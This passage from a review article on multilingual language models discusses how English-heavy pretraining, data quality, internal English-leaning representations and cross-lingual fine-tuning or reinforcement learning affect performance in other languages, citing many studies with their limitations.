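These tests used five worked examples, so they aren't zero-shot. The mixed models also trained on more text in total, so the comparison holds the amount of Arabic fixed but not the compute. Still, the result doesn't seem limited to one team. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that the best mix in a similar setting was 97.5% English and 2.5% target language.

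### Better text and later English

The web has more text in English than in other languages, and developers have put more work into cleaning it. For *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, always half English and half one of 13 other languages, and varied only the quality of the text. Better English text improved zero-shot scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the starting scores. When the company improved the other language's text as well, the average gain was 16.9%. Each language's share stayed at 50%, so at least some of what people attribute to a language's low share may come from poor text.

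DatologyAI then trained 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, about 8% of them non-English. That is roughly 80 billion tokens over 13 languages, or an average of 6 billion each. The 8-billion-parameter model beat two smaller open models that had used about ten times as much computing. The results are good evidence that a small non-English share doesn't have to produce a weak model. But DatologyAI didn't train a matching model with, say, 30% non-English text, so they don't show that 8% is as good. The company also has an interest in showing that data preparation works.

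Models can also do better in English without training on more of it. In *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026), small models did better in English than in French on question answering, entailment and a grammar test, even when the training text in the two languages matched in size and type. The paper suggests that differences between the languages or the datasets cause the gap. The French entailment questions are translated from English, which may contribute.

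The timing of the English may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 37% English at first and about 70% later. The model caught up in English with one that had over 70% English from the start, and stayed ahead in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in several orders and found that the final loss in non-English languages was about the same. Gamayun's advantage may simply come from training on more non-English text.

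### Cloned languages and stray foreign text

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested whether a dominant language could help a smaller one by using two copies of English. They gave every token in the vocabulary a duplicate with a different number, then encoded some texts with the originals and others with the duplicates. This in effect created two languages with identical grammar and meaning but no words in common. Most of the models had 85 million parameters and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens.

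When the two copies of English each made up half the text, the model did slightly worse than one trained on half as much ordinary English. It had not learned that the languages were the same. With a 90/10 split, it did as well in the rarer copy as a monolingual model would have with twice as much text in that copy. In these short runs, the model still did worse in the rarer copy than it did with a 50/50 split, but it learned more from each token of that copy. After four times as much training, the 90/10 model did better than the 50/50 model in both copies.

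Real languages gave a weaker result. With 10% French and 90% English, and a vocabulary that let the languages share tokens, the model learned French as well as it would have from 1.27 times as much French text alone. This benefit disappeared with longer training but was greater in larger models (up to about 300 million parameters). Schäfer and colleagues concluded that they couldn't show that the imbalance itself caused the benefit. French benefits from the large amount of English, but that doesn't mean it benefits from being rare.

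Researchers were puzzled that models trained on "English" text could handle other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that the text included other languages. Using a language-identification program, they estimated that six popular English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, always under 1% of the total. They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were not English, but in one collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were English, often unusual dialogue.

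The researchers then tested the models in about 50 languages. For RoBERTa, the amount of stray text in a language in the training data correlated at 0.59 to 0.67 with how well the model's internal representations could be used to identify parts of speech in that language. For T5, the correlation was only 0.13, probably because its tokenizer replaced many unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token. A model can therefore learn something about a language from text that makes up less than 1% of its corpus, provided the tokenizer preserves the characters.

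Stray text in other languages can't fully explain why these models represent different languages similarly. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines models trained separately on much cleaner corpora. A check of 5,000 lines from each corpus found English in 0.08% of the French lines and none of the Russian ones. The models' representations still partly matched across languages. The paper rules out contamination as the reason, with some reservations about the low-resource corpora, which were less clean.

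Contamination could still affect the results of newer experiments. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models without an English corpus and found that English loss fell as they added more text in high-resource languages such as German and French. They attribute this to the similarity between these languages and English. That is plausible, but German and French web pages also contain a fair amount of English.

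### Knowledge of Japan follows training on Japanese

So far, English has looked like a decent substitute for some of the missing text in another language, but it is a poor substitute for text about local culture. Takase and Honda compared models from several developers on Japanese questions, measuring training compute as parameters multiplied by training tokens. Scores on exams translated into Japanese rose with the logarithm of total compute, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text alone. A logarithmic rise means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

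Sarashina2.2, a 3-billion-parameter model with a lot of Japanese in its training data, scored 68.2% on the Japanese quiz JAQKET, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 49.9%. But on the Japanese version of MMLU-ProX, Qwen2.5 scored 61.2% and Sarashina2.2 scored 30.2%.

Takase and Honda also looked at models that other teams had trained further on Japanese. One version of Llama 3.1 rose from 27.5% to 65.5% on JAQKET, about as much as expected from the extra Japanese training. Its Japanese exam score also rose from 28.7% to 36.2%, while its English score stayed about the same. This suggests that Japanese text helps with translated exams, even if total training compute predicts scores better across many models.

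The fits are loose, with R² values of 0.60 for the exams and 0.57 for culture. The models differ in much besides training compute, the amounts of Japanese are estimates, and Japanese is the only language in the analysis. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can learn arithmetic from text in any language, while English web pages contain little about Japanese television.

### Predicting scores from distance and data

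In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (March 2026), Guo and Sasano tried to predict which languages a finished model would do well in. They tested six models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in 37 languages that each make up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl. They used MMLU-ProX, Belebele (a reading-comprehension test), and a round-trip test in which the model translates an English sentence into another language and back.

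They used two main predictors. One was syntactic distance, a measure of how much a language's sentence structure differs from that of English. The other was the logarithm of the number of web pages in the language. Correlations with scores ranged from −0.41 to −0.78 for distance and from 0.20 to 0.82 for pages, depending on the model and test. They also combined the two:

*f* = *w* × 10 × (1 − distance) + (1 − *w*) × log₁₀(pages),

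and chose the weight *w* that gave the highest correlation in each case. The combined measure reached 0.60 to 0.87. Korean, for example, does worse on the round trip than its number of web pages would suggest, and its distance from English accounts for much of the shortfall.

Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because Guo and Sasano chose *w* using the same scores they were predicting. Setting *w* to 0 or 1 gives back one of the original predictors, so the best *w* can't do worse than either on those scores. They say they wanted to see whether the two factors complement each other, not to build a forecasting tool. A test on languages left out of the fitting would have been more convincing.

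This is also weaker evidence about causes than a training experiment, because nobody varied the training data. As with the exam results, languages with more text also tend to have better tokenizer support and more post-training data. Distance from English has a similar problem, since an English exam may be harder to translate into Korean than into Dutch.

### From small models to large ones

The largest model in these controlled experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most had under 3 billion. Longpre and colleagues found that languages interfere with each other less in larger models, and Jeha and colleagues found that larger models gain more from added English. If both trends continue, English should do less harm in a frontier model than in a small one.

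The specific percentages probably don't carry over to larger models and corpora. In the experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, harm began at around 40% English, which left 60 billion tokens for the other 29 languages. A 15-trillion-token corpus that is 92% English, the estimated share for Llama 3.1, leaves 1.2 trillion, twenty times as much. Llama's higher English share therefore doesn't mean that its other languages must suffer, but they still might, since a larger model can make use of more text and the 1.2 trillion tokens are spread very unevenly. Jeha and colleagues found that the best share changed more than threefold between models of 380 million and 1.43 billion parameters, so extrapolating to a model a hundred times larger is mostly guesswork.

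Data from *ÜberWeb* was also used to train Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them used for each token. DatologyAI reports strong multilingual results for the amount of computing used. This shows that its methods can work at that scale, but not how the language mix affected the results, because no second version was trained on a different mix. Training one would test this directly, but would cost about as much as training the first.

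## Whether models work through English internally

Adding English text to the training data can improve a model's Arabic, perhaps because the model handles the two languages in partly the same way. Some researchers go further and propose that models work through English internally. On this view, a model's early layers convert an Arabic question into a representation close to that of its English version, the middle layers use that representation to find the answer, and the last layers convert the answer into Arabic.

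If models work through English internally, that would explain why they are better in English and also why they are decent in languages they have seen little of. An English question needs hardly any conversion, while with an Arabic one the model can make mistakes converting the question into English or the answer back into Arabic. But the model only needs enough Arabic to do these conversions, which should take far less data than learning every subject again in Arabic. This also implies that much of the gap between English and other languages comes from conversion errors, so translating the question well into English should remove a lot of it.

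### Reading the middle layers as words

A language model is a stack of layers, 80 of them in the largest Llama 2. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *U* that has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives each entry a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

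probabilities = softmax(*U* × *h*).

The vector has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this final step early, for example after layer 50. This method, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to look for English inside Llama 2. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" with no translation. The correct next token is "花" (flower). They picked words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could track the probability of "花" and of "flower" from layer to layer. In the largest model, neither the Chinese nor the English word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable,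 although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions of Llama 2 behaved similarly.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each vector affects the choice of the next token, and found that only a small part does until the final layers. The rest can hold information that the logit lens doesn't show. Their interpretation is that the middle layers contain concepts, not that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into the word "flower". They think these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because Llama 2 learned mostly from English.

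### English in longer sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers for "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalents appeared for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le". Overall, English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but not for most grammatical words in Llama and Aya.

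| Model | Languages listed for its training | Words that went through English when writing Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B (Cohere) | 23 | 41% |

The order fits the idea that more multilingual training makes a model rely less on English, and Aya is the only one of the four that lists Mandarin. But four models is a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Mixtral and Llama both list French and German, yet Mixtral averaged 68% over the four languages tested and Llama 55%. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely on English more, but Mixtral is smaller than Llama only in the number of parameters it uses for each token, not in total.

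The logit lens only observes a model, so the researchers also tried steering models towards a topic. They computed a steering vector, such as the model's vector for "love" minus its vector for "hate", and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it was writing. They counted a success if the sentence contained the target word and stayed coherent. Steering vectors computed from English generally worked best, even compared with Dutch vectors for Dutch text and Mandarin vectors for Mandarin text.

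If the internal space were not centred on any one language, the language of the sentences used to make the vector should hardly matter, so this result is better evidence for an English-centred space than the logit lens alone. Another possible explanation is that a model that is best at English produces a cleaner vector for "animal" from English sentences than from Dutch ones.

Schut and colleagues also blended a model's vectors for the same prompt in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch. Accuracy changed little, staying roughly between the levels for the two languages, which suggests that the model stores the fact in a form usable in both. When they blended German and English in Llama, the model was more likely to answer in English.

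### A shared space that may only look English

The logit lens can only return entries from the model's vocabulary. If a middle layer represented the concept of a flower independently of any language, the lens would still rank the available tokens, and "flower" might come first because it is a whole token that appeared very often in training. The middle layers would then look English through the lens even if they were language-neutral.

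*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence that language models use concepts shared between languages. The researchers used activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. For example, they gave Llama 2 several prompts to translate the word for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged the model's vectors for the word and inserted the average into a prompt to translate the word for "lemon" from French into Chinese.

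With vectors averaged across five languages, Llama 2 produced the Chinese word for "book" with an even higher probability than when the vectors came from one language. If the model kept a separate concept of a book for each language, averaging should have made the word less likely. Several other models, including Aya 23, showed the same improvement. None of the five input languages was English, so the model can use a concept without first being shown the English word. But the average could still lie closer to English than to any of the five languages, so a shared concept isn't necessarily neutral. The words were also simple, and the researchers note that they didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit".

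Another way to avoid the vocabulary problem is to compare the vectors directly. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, described each language at each layer by the region its vectors occupy, then worked out which region each token fitted best. If English dominated, tokens from other languages should often have landed in the English region. In mGPT and BLOOM few did, and tokens that landed outside their own language's region did so somewhat more often in the Hindi region. But these models have under two billion parameters, and English makes up only about 30% of BLOOM's training data, so the results are weak evidence about a model whose corpus is 90% English.

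*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the competing methods to the same vectors from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens found the most English. The region method and a "tuned lens", which applies a learned correction to each layer's vectors before converting them to words, mostly pointed to the language of the task.

Bayazit and colleagues couldn't say which method was right, because no independent record shows which language a middle layer is "in". All three methods could be biased. The logit lens may favour English for the reason above. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so when the answer is in Chinese, it could show Chinese even if the middle layers worked in English. The region method learns from text in each input language, so it may pick up traces of the input instead of the language the model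 is working in.

The results also differed between models when the method stayed the same. In translation between languages other than English, English words competed most strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya 23, and least in Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages. A flaw in the logit lens can't easily explain these differences, although the models' vocabularies also differ. Most likely, models share concepts between languages, those concepts lean towards English in models trained mostly on English, and the logit lens exaggerates the lean.

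### Measuring alignment question by question

Even if a model's internal representations lean towards English, that may not affect its answers. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is more likely to get a question right when its internal representation of the question is close to that of the same question in English. They covered 24 languages and three tasks: reading comprehension, choosing the right ending for a story, and common-sense reasoning about causes and effects.

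Their index, DALI, gives each question a 1 or a 0 at each layer. Take the premise "I am a cat" with two possible endings, "Meow!" and "Woof!", and the French version, "Je suis un chat", with "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!". The researchers join each ending to its premise, record the model's vector for each of the four texts, and compute how similar every English text is to every French one. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the results are:

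| | French: cat, "Miaou!" | French: cat, "Ouaf!" |
|---|---|---|
| English: cat, "Meow!" | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| English: cat, "Woof!" | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Both correct pairs (0.91 and 0.90) are more similar than both mismatched pairs (0.85 and 0.87), so the index is 1. If the similarity between "Woof!" and "Miaou!" were 0.92, the index would be 0, because the model would have failed to match the endings across the two languages.

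A question with two endings can pass this test by luck, so a stricter version also requires each correct pair to be more similar than the two endings in the same language. In one middle layer, 92.9% of the Hindi story questions passed the ordinary test and 64.9% passed the strict one. A third measure checks whether the French premise is closer to its English version than to any other premise in the test.

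Ravisankar and colleagues took the questions a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered correctly in the other language. For Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was higher for the questions it got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The comparisons aren't independent, since they cover 11 combinations of language and task, each measured in three ways. This is decent evidence that alignment accompanies correct answers, but it doesn't show that alignment causes them, because a bad translation could lower both alignment and accuracy.

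To test causation, the researchers used activation patching on questions that Llama answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They copied the vector from a chosen layer of the English run into the same layer of the run in the other language. In Italian reading comprehension, patching at layer 14 of 32, at the second-to-last token of the prompt, corrected 102 of the 148 such questions.

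Some of these corrections could have happened because the English vector carried the answer letter, such as "B", rather than the meaning of the question. So the researchers also patched in vectors from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. Of the 102 corrections, 61 happened only with the matching question. So for about 41% of the Italian failures, giving the model the English representation of the meaning was enough to fix the answer. Alignment therefore likely plays a causal role, at least in Llama 3.1 8B and the languages it officially supports, the only ones the patching covered.

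The experiment doesn't show that the helpful representation has to be English. Ravisankar and colleagues never patched a correct Spanish run into a failed Italian one, which might have worked as well. Results in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) hint that it would. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards the internal features it uses when reasoning in English recovered between 25% and 33% of the gap on maths problems in languages such as Thai and Korean, without translation, and so did pushing it towards the features it uses when reasoning in Spanish.

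*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), which compares models each trained to reason in one language, also points to shared middle layers. Copying some middle layers from the English model into a model that reasons in another language closed most of the remaining gap between them. The second model still wrote its reasoning in its own language, so it could use skills learned in English without writing in English.

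### Translating the question or reasoning in English

Users can translate a question into English or ask the model to reason in English. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared English reasoning with reasoning in the question's own language for 12 Southeast Asian languages. English was at least as good throughout, and it helped most in low-resource languages and more on science questions than on school maths. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice made almost no difference in maths. The prompt for English reasoning also had English instructions, which may explain some of the benefit for other models.

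The newest strong models have little to gain from reasoning in English. Gemini 3.7 Flash, told to reason in the language of the question, scored 86.1% on science in eight low-resource languages and 86.5% in English, so matching the English score would add less than half a point. Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.2% and 68.2%, so it had much more room to improve.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that open reasoning models usually ignored instructions to reason in a low-resource language and continued in English. To make the models use the target language, the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning in that language, which mostly worked. The table gives accuracy on a translated version of MMLU before and after this change.

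| Model | English: told / forced | Hindi: told / forced | Swahili: told / forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 77 / 71 | 70 / 54 | 48 / 24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 / 80 | 58 / 73 | 43 / 40 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 69 / 69 | 52 / 43 | 20 / 16 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 84 / 86 | 65 / 75 | 63 / 62 |

Qwen3 14B lost half its score when reasoning in Swahili, while the two largest models lost only one to three points. Part of the smaller model's loss comes from the method, since its English score also fell by six points when the researchers wrote the opening words in English. In Hindi, the larger models did better when forced to use the language, but that doesn't necessarily mean they reason better in it. Qwen3 32B scored 12 points below the smaller Qwen3 model when merely told to use Hindi, so the instruction itself may have disrupted its answers.

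Models acting as agents, which call tools to complete tasks, also tend to write their reasoning in English. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) told Gemma 3 27B and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, to reason in the language of the task. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the models did so less than 1% of the time. This preference isn't evidence about the middle layers, however, because a model could plan with language-neutral concepts and still write the plan in English if its post-training rewarded English reasoning.

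If post-training is the cause, training a model to reason in other languages should help, but the results so far are mixed. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares rewarding models for reasoning in English with rewarding them for reasoning in the language of the question. The average difference was fairly small in its broader tests, but English was well ahead for some combinations of model and language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese. At best, it matched strong models that reasoned in English, and it did worse than the baselines on questions about Japanese culture, where one might expect Japanese reasoning to help.

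Translation is most useful when the model has trouble understanding the question. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained models to trigger an English translation only when it was likely to help. Qwen3 4B scored an average of 8.4 percentage points higher than with standard reinforcement learning, with particularly large gains in low-resource languages. This fits the patching results, since a translation provides the English version of a question the model failed to convert by itself. When a model already understands the question, translating it adds computation and another chance for error.

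Translation can also make answers worse. *No One Fits All* (2026) lists poor translations, culturally specific tasks and models with less English bias among the cases where translation fails, and *CulturALL* (2026) reports lower accuracy when questions about local situations were translated into English. Translating first is still worth trying for a small open model and a question in Lao or Swahili, but there is now little reason to do it for a recent frontier model and a widely spoken language.

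## Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

A model may write its reasoning in English because it was post-trained on reasoning written in English. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues note in *English is Not All You Need* (2026) that developers still do most post-training in English. This could widen the gap between English and other languages, whatever the pretraining corpus contains.

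Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning requires written answers for the model to copy, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own attempts.

In a transfer experiment, researchers might fine-tune one copy of a model on English maths problems and another on Swahili translations of them, then test both in Swahili. If the English-trained copy does as well as the other, its skill has transferred fully. A language is "unseen" in these experiments if it is absent from the fine-tuning data, even if it was in the pretraining data.

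### What English examples taught Llama 2

Around 2024, several teams argued that instruction tuning needed only a few examples in languages other than English. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, used none. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 15,000 English requests and answers, then tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers rated its answers to 30 requests on a scale from 0 to 2.

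Helpfulness averaged 1.77 in English and 1.35 in the other three languages. So the model could follow requests in languages absent from its fine-tuning data, even though its pretraining data was about 90% English. Its answers in those languages were mostly fluent (1.81) but less factual than its English answers (1.46 compared with 1.80). For example, it explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in other languages.

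More examples in those languages didn't fix this. When Chirkova and Nikoulina added machine translations of the training set, factuality outside English fell to 1.24 and helpfulness to 1.09. Thirty requests are too few to measure the drop precisely, but GPT-3.5's ratings of a larger set of answers also fell. This is probably because instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to answer, and translated answers add few new facts.

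If so, fine-tuning in other languages should also improve answers in English. *XL-Suite* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on data with no English answers still wrote better answers in English, and suggests that the models had learned better structure and formatting.

### Adding other languages to English

Dhaliwal and colleagues tested the language mix much more thoroughly, with 220 fine-tuning runs covering two tasks, 22 language mixes and five models. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. They started from pretraining-only versions so that the developers' instruction tuning couldn't affect the results.

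One task was school maths, with 10,000 training problems per language and MGSM as the test. The other was API calling, in which the model reads a conversation and writes a command for a piece of software, such as a calculator. A command counted as correct only if its name and all its details exactly matched the expected answer. For this task, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate about 3,000 English examples and kept the command names in English.

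They tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and never trained on Telugu. They used French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai only for training. The table shows the median changes, in percentage points, when they trained on English plus one other language instead of English alone.

| Language of the test | API calling | Maths | How often two languages beat English alone |
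|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75% |
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
| A language in neither | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74% |

English-only training was usually not the best choice, even for English. Adding another language improved English results only slightly (3.4 points on MGSM is eight or nine questions), which would mean little for a single model, but the improvement appeared in most comparisons. The added language gained more than English did, so the gap between them shrank. But on maths, English gained more than the languages left out of training, so its lead over those languages may have grown slightly.

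These results don't show that variety itself helped, because the models trained on two languages also had twice as many examples. The extra examples were translations of the same problems, but they still gave the models more training. A better comparison would include a model trained on twice as many English examples, perhaps with each problem reworded. However, the researchers trained every model for up to six passes through its data and kept the best version, so the English-only models probably weren't just undertrained.

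With still more languages, results kept improving in low-resource languages but levelled off in high-resource ones. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got clearly worse with many languages, and only on API calling.

Dhaliwal and colleagues then examined whether training on a wide mix of languages could replace training in the test language. They compared models trained on four, six or nine languages, not including the test language, with models trained on the test language and one other. The two-language model for a Spanish test was trained on English and Spanish. When the test was in English, the models trained on the wider mix had no English examples of the task.

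For Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, models trained without English examples matched or beat those trained with them on English tests in every case with six or nine training languages, and in 75% of cases with four. The figures for Spanish and Japanese were 100% and 87.5%. Results were worse for low-resource languages. Even with nine other languages in training, the models matched those trained on the test language in only 62.5% of cases and never beat them.

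A "match" here means that a statistical test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the scores are equal. The percentages also seem to rest on very few cases: with two models and two tasks, 75% for English would be three out of four, and the exception was in maths. The models had also learned English very well in pretraining, so the finding is only that they didn't need to be fine-tuned on these tasks in English.

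### Separating variety from familiarity and quantity

In this design, a model trained on nine languages has 90,000 maths examples, and one trained on two has 20,000. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) shows how much this kind of difference can matter. In its main task, a model reads two sentences containing the same word and judges whether the word has the same meaning in both. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task is a demanding test of transfer because languages divide meanings differently. In English, "mole" can mean an animal or a mark on the skin, while the Hindi word for the skin mark, "til", also means a sesame seed.

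They fine-tuned several models on data in one language or many. The table shows how XLM-R, an older model pretrained on 100 languages, did on the German test.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Includes German? | Accuracy in German, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 122,400 | Yes | 83.7 |
| English | 15,100 | No | 67.8 |
| All languages, reduced | 8,750 | Yes | 75.1 |
| English, reduced | 8,750 | No | 69.3 |
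| All languages except German, reduced | 8,750 | No | 67.6 |

The large apparent benefit of training in a variety of languages disappears when both models have the same number of examples and neither is fine-tuned on the task in German. In the first two rows, the multilingual model leads the English-only model by 15.9 points, but it had eight times as many examples. When both have 8,750, the lead falls to 5.8 points. When German is also removed from the multilingual mix, that model falls 1.7 points behind. This last difference is too small to mean much, since the English model's own score rose by 1.5 points when it had fewer examples.

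Most of the original lead came from the German examples. A model trained on the full German data alone scored 84.4%, slightly above the one trained on everything. The test takes its answers from the dictionary Wiktionary, and people agreed with those answers only 74% of the time, so some of the gain from German examples may come from learning how Wiktionary separates meanings rather than from skill in German.

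XLM-R also did better in French, Chinese and Hindi after English-only training than after training on the multilingual mix, when the amount of data was equal and the test language was left out. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the English examples were of better quality. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, however, German was the best source language overall. On one Chinese test, the German-trained model scored 75.9% and the English-trained one 71.1%. But on Hindi, the German-trained model scored 47.2%, worse than guessing, while the English-trained one scored 66.2%.

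The Llama 3 results also weaken the paper's broader conclusion that variety has no benefit of its own. The multilingual version beat the English-only version on all six non-English tests, by 1.6 to 5.3 points, even though its fine-tuning data was no larger and excluded the test language. Llama 3 is the only one of these models that resembles a modern chatbot, but the comparison is less controlled because its pretraining data may have included the test data and its prompts included an explanation of the task in English.

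The results of Dhaliwal and colleagues avoid part of this confusion, because they report seen and unseen languages separately. They also fitted a formula to the scores from all their runs to estimate the effect of each factor. Having the test language in training was worth 8.9 points. The number of training languages, *L*, was worth

0.053 × √(*L* / 10),

so going from one language to ten added

0.053 × (1 − √0.1) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

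By this estimate, fine-tuning in the test language helps more than twice as much as going from one language to ten. The 3.6 points still combine the effect of variety with the effect of having more examples.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

*GRPO Beyond English* covers the language of the training questions as well as the language of the reasoning. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a common form of reinforcement learning. In this case the model makes eight attempts at each question, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

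advantage = reward − average reward of the eight attempts.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and two of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The study also used smaller rewards for the right format and for reasoning in a chosen language.

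The researchers trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles in arithmetic, logic, games and other areas. Each training run used questions in one of 11 languages or in all 11. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new examples of the puzzle types used in training and on puzzle types not used in training. Training gave all of these models a bonus reward for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

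| Test language | Practised types: trained in English | Practised types: trained in test language | New types: trained in English | New types: trained in test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

On the types of puzzle used in training, training in English raised English scores by 25.9 points and scores in the other ten training languages by 17.3 to 22.9, so the gap between English and those languages widened by 3 to 9 points. Training in Swahili helped Swahili more, raising its scores by 32.2 points and English scores by 20.4. The training language mattered much less on new types of puzzle. There, training in English worked as well for French as training in French, but less well for Swahili than training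 in Swahili.

In the reinforcement learning study, training on all 11 languages raised the English score by 23.8 points, less than training on English alone did. Dhaliwal and colleagues, however, found that adding other languages improved performance in English. The amount of English training probably explains much of the difference. Every reinforcement learning run had the same number of steps, so questions in other languages replaced English ones, while Dhaliwal's team kept all the English examples and added examples in other languages. The pretraining experiments showed a similar contrast between replacing English text and adding to it.

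The language of the training puzzles could greatly affect performance on hard maths, which wasn't part of the training. The ordinary Qwen3 models, which Alibaba had already post-trained, got worse at hard maths after the puzzle training. Qwen3 8B started at roughly 39%. Averaged over 18 test languages, its score fell by 3.9 points after training in English, 8.6 after Spanish, 12.7 after German and 28.5 after Telugu. Even on hard maths in Telugu, its score fell by 21.7 points after training in Telugu, but only 3.7 after training in English.

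The pretraining-only version of Qwen3 8B didn't show this pattern. It gained 16.8 points on hard maths after training in English and 17.8 after training in Swahili, so English questions didn't seem to teach maths better. They did, however, help the post-trained model keep what it already knew. Perhaps Qwen3 learned to solve hard problems mainly from English questions in post-training, and further English practice keeps that skill in use, but the experiments don't test this.

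The damage could also affect English in particular. After training in Swahili, Qwen3 4B lost 19.2 points when given English instructions for tasks that involve English words, such as sorting them or spelling them backwards. With Swahili instructions, it improved by 6.6 points on the same kinds of task.

These losses may be partly avoidable, because the researchers left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point and used the same settings for every language. They also ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two aren't reliable. The large losses on hard maths are more convincing because they appeared in all three sizes of post-trained Qwen3 and with many training languages.

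### Answering in the wrong language

Maths answers are numbers and the API commands have English names, so a model could score well on both tasks without being able to write a sentence in the user's language. Tests with longer answers have revealed a more basic failure, in which the model answers a Korean question in English.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often models respond in the wrong language, testing 15 languages. They ran a language-identification program on each line of a response and counted the response as correct only if every line was in the expected language. Llama 3 70B passed 46.0% of the time overall, with 98.3% in Spanish, 31.0% in German and 0% in Korean. Llama 3.1 70B, a later version, passed 99.0% of the time overall and 100% in Korean, and GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time.

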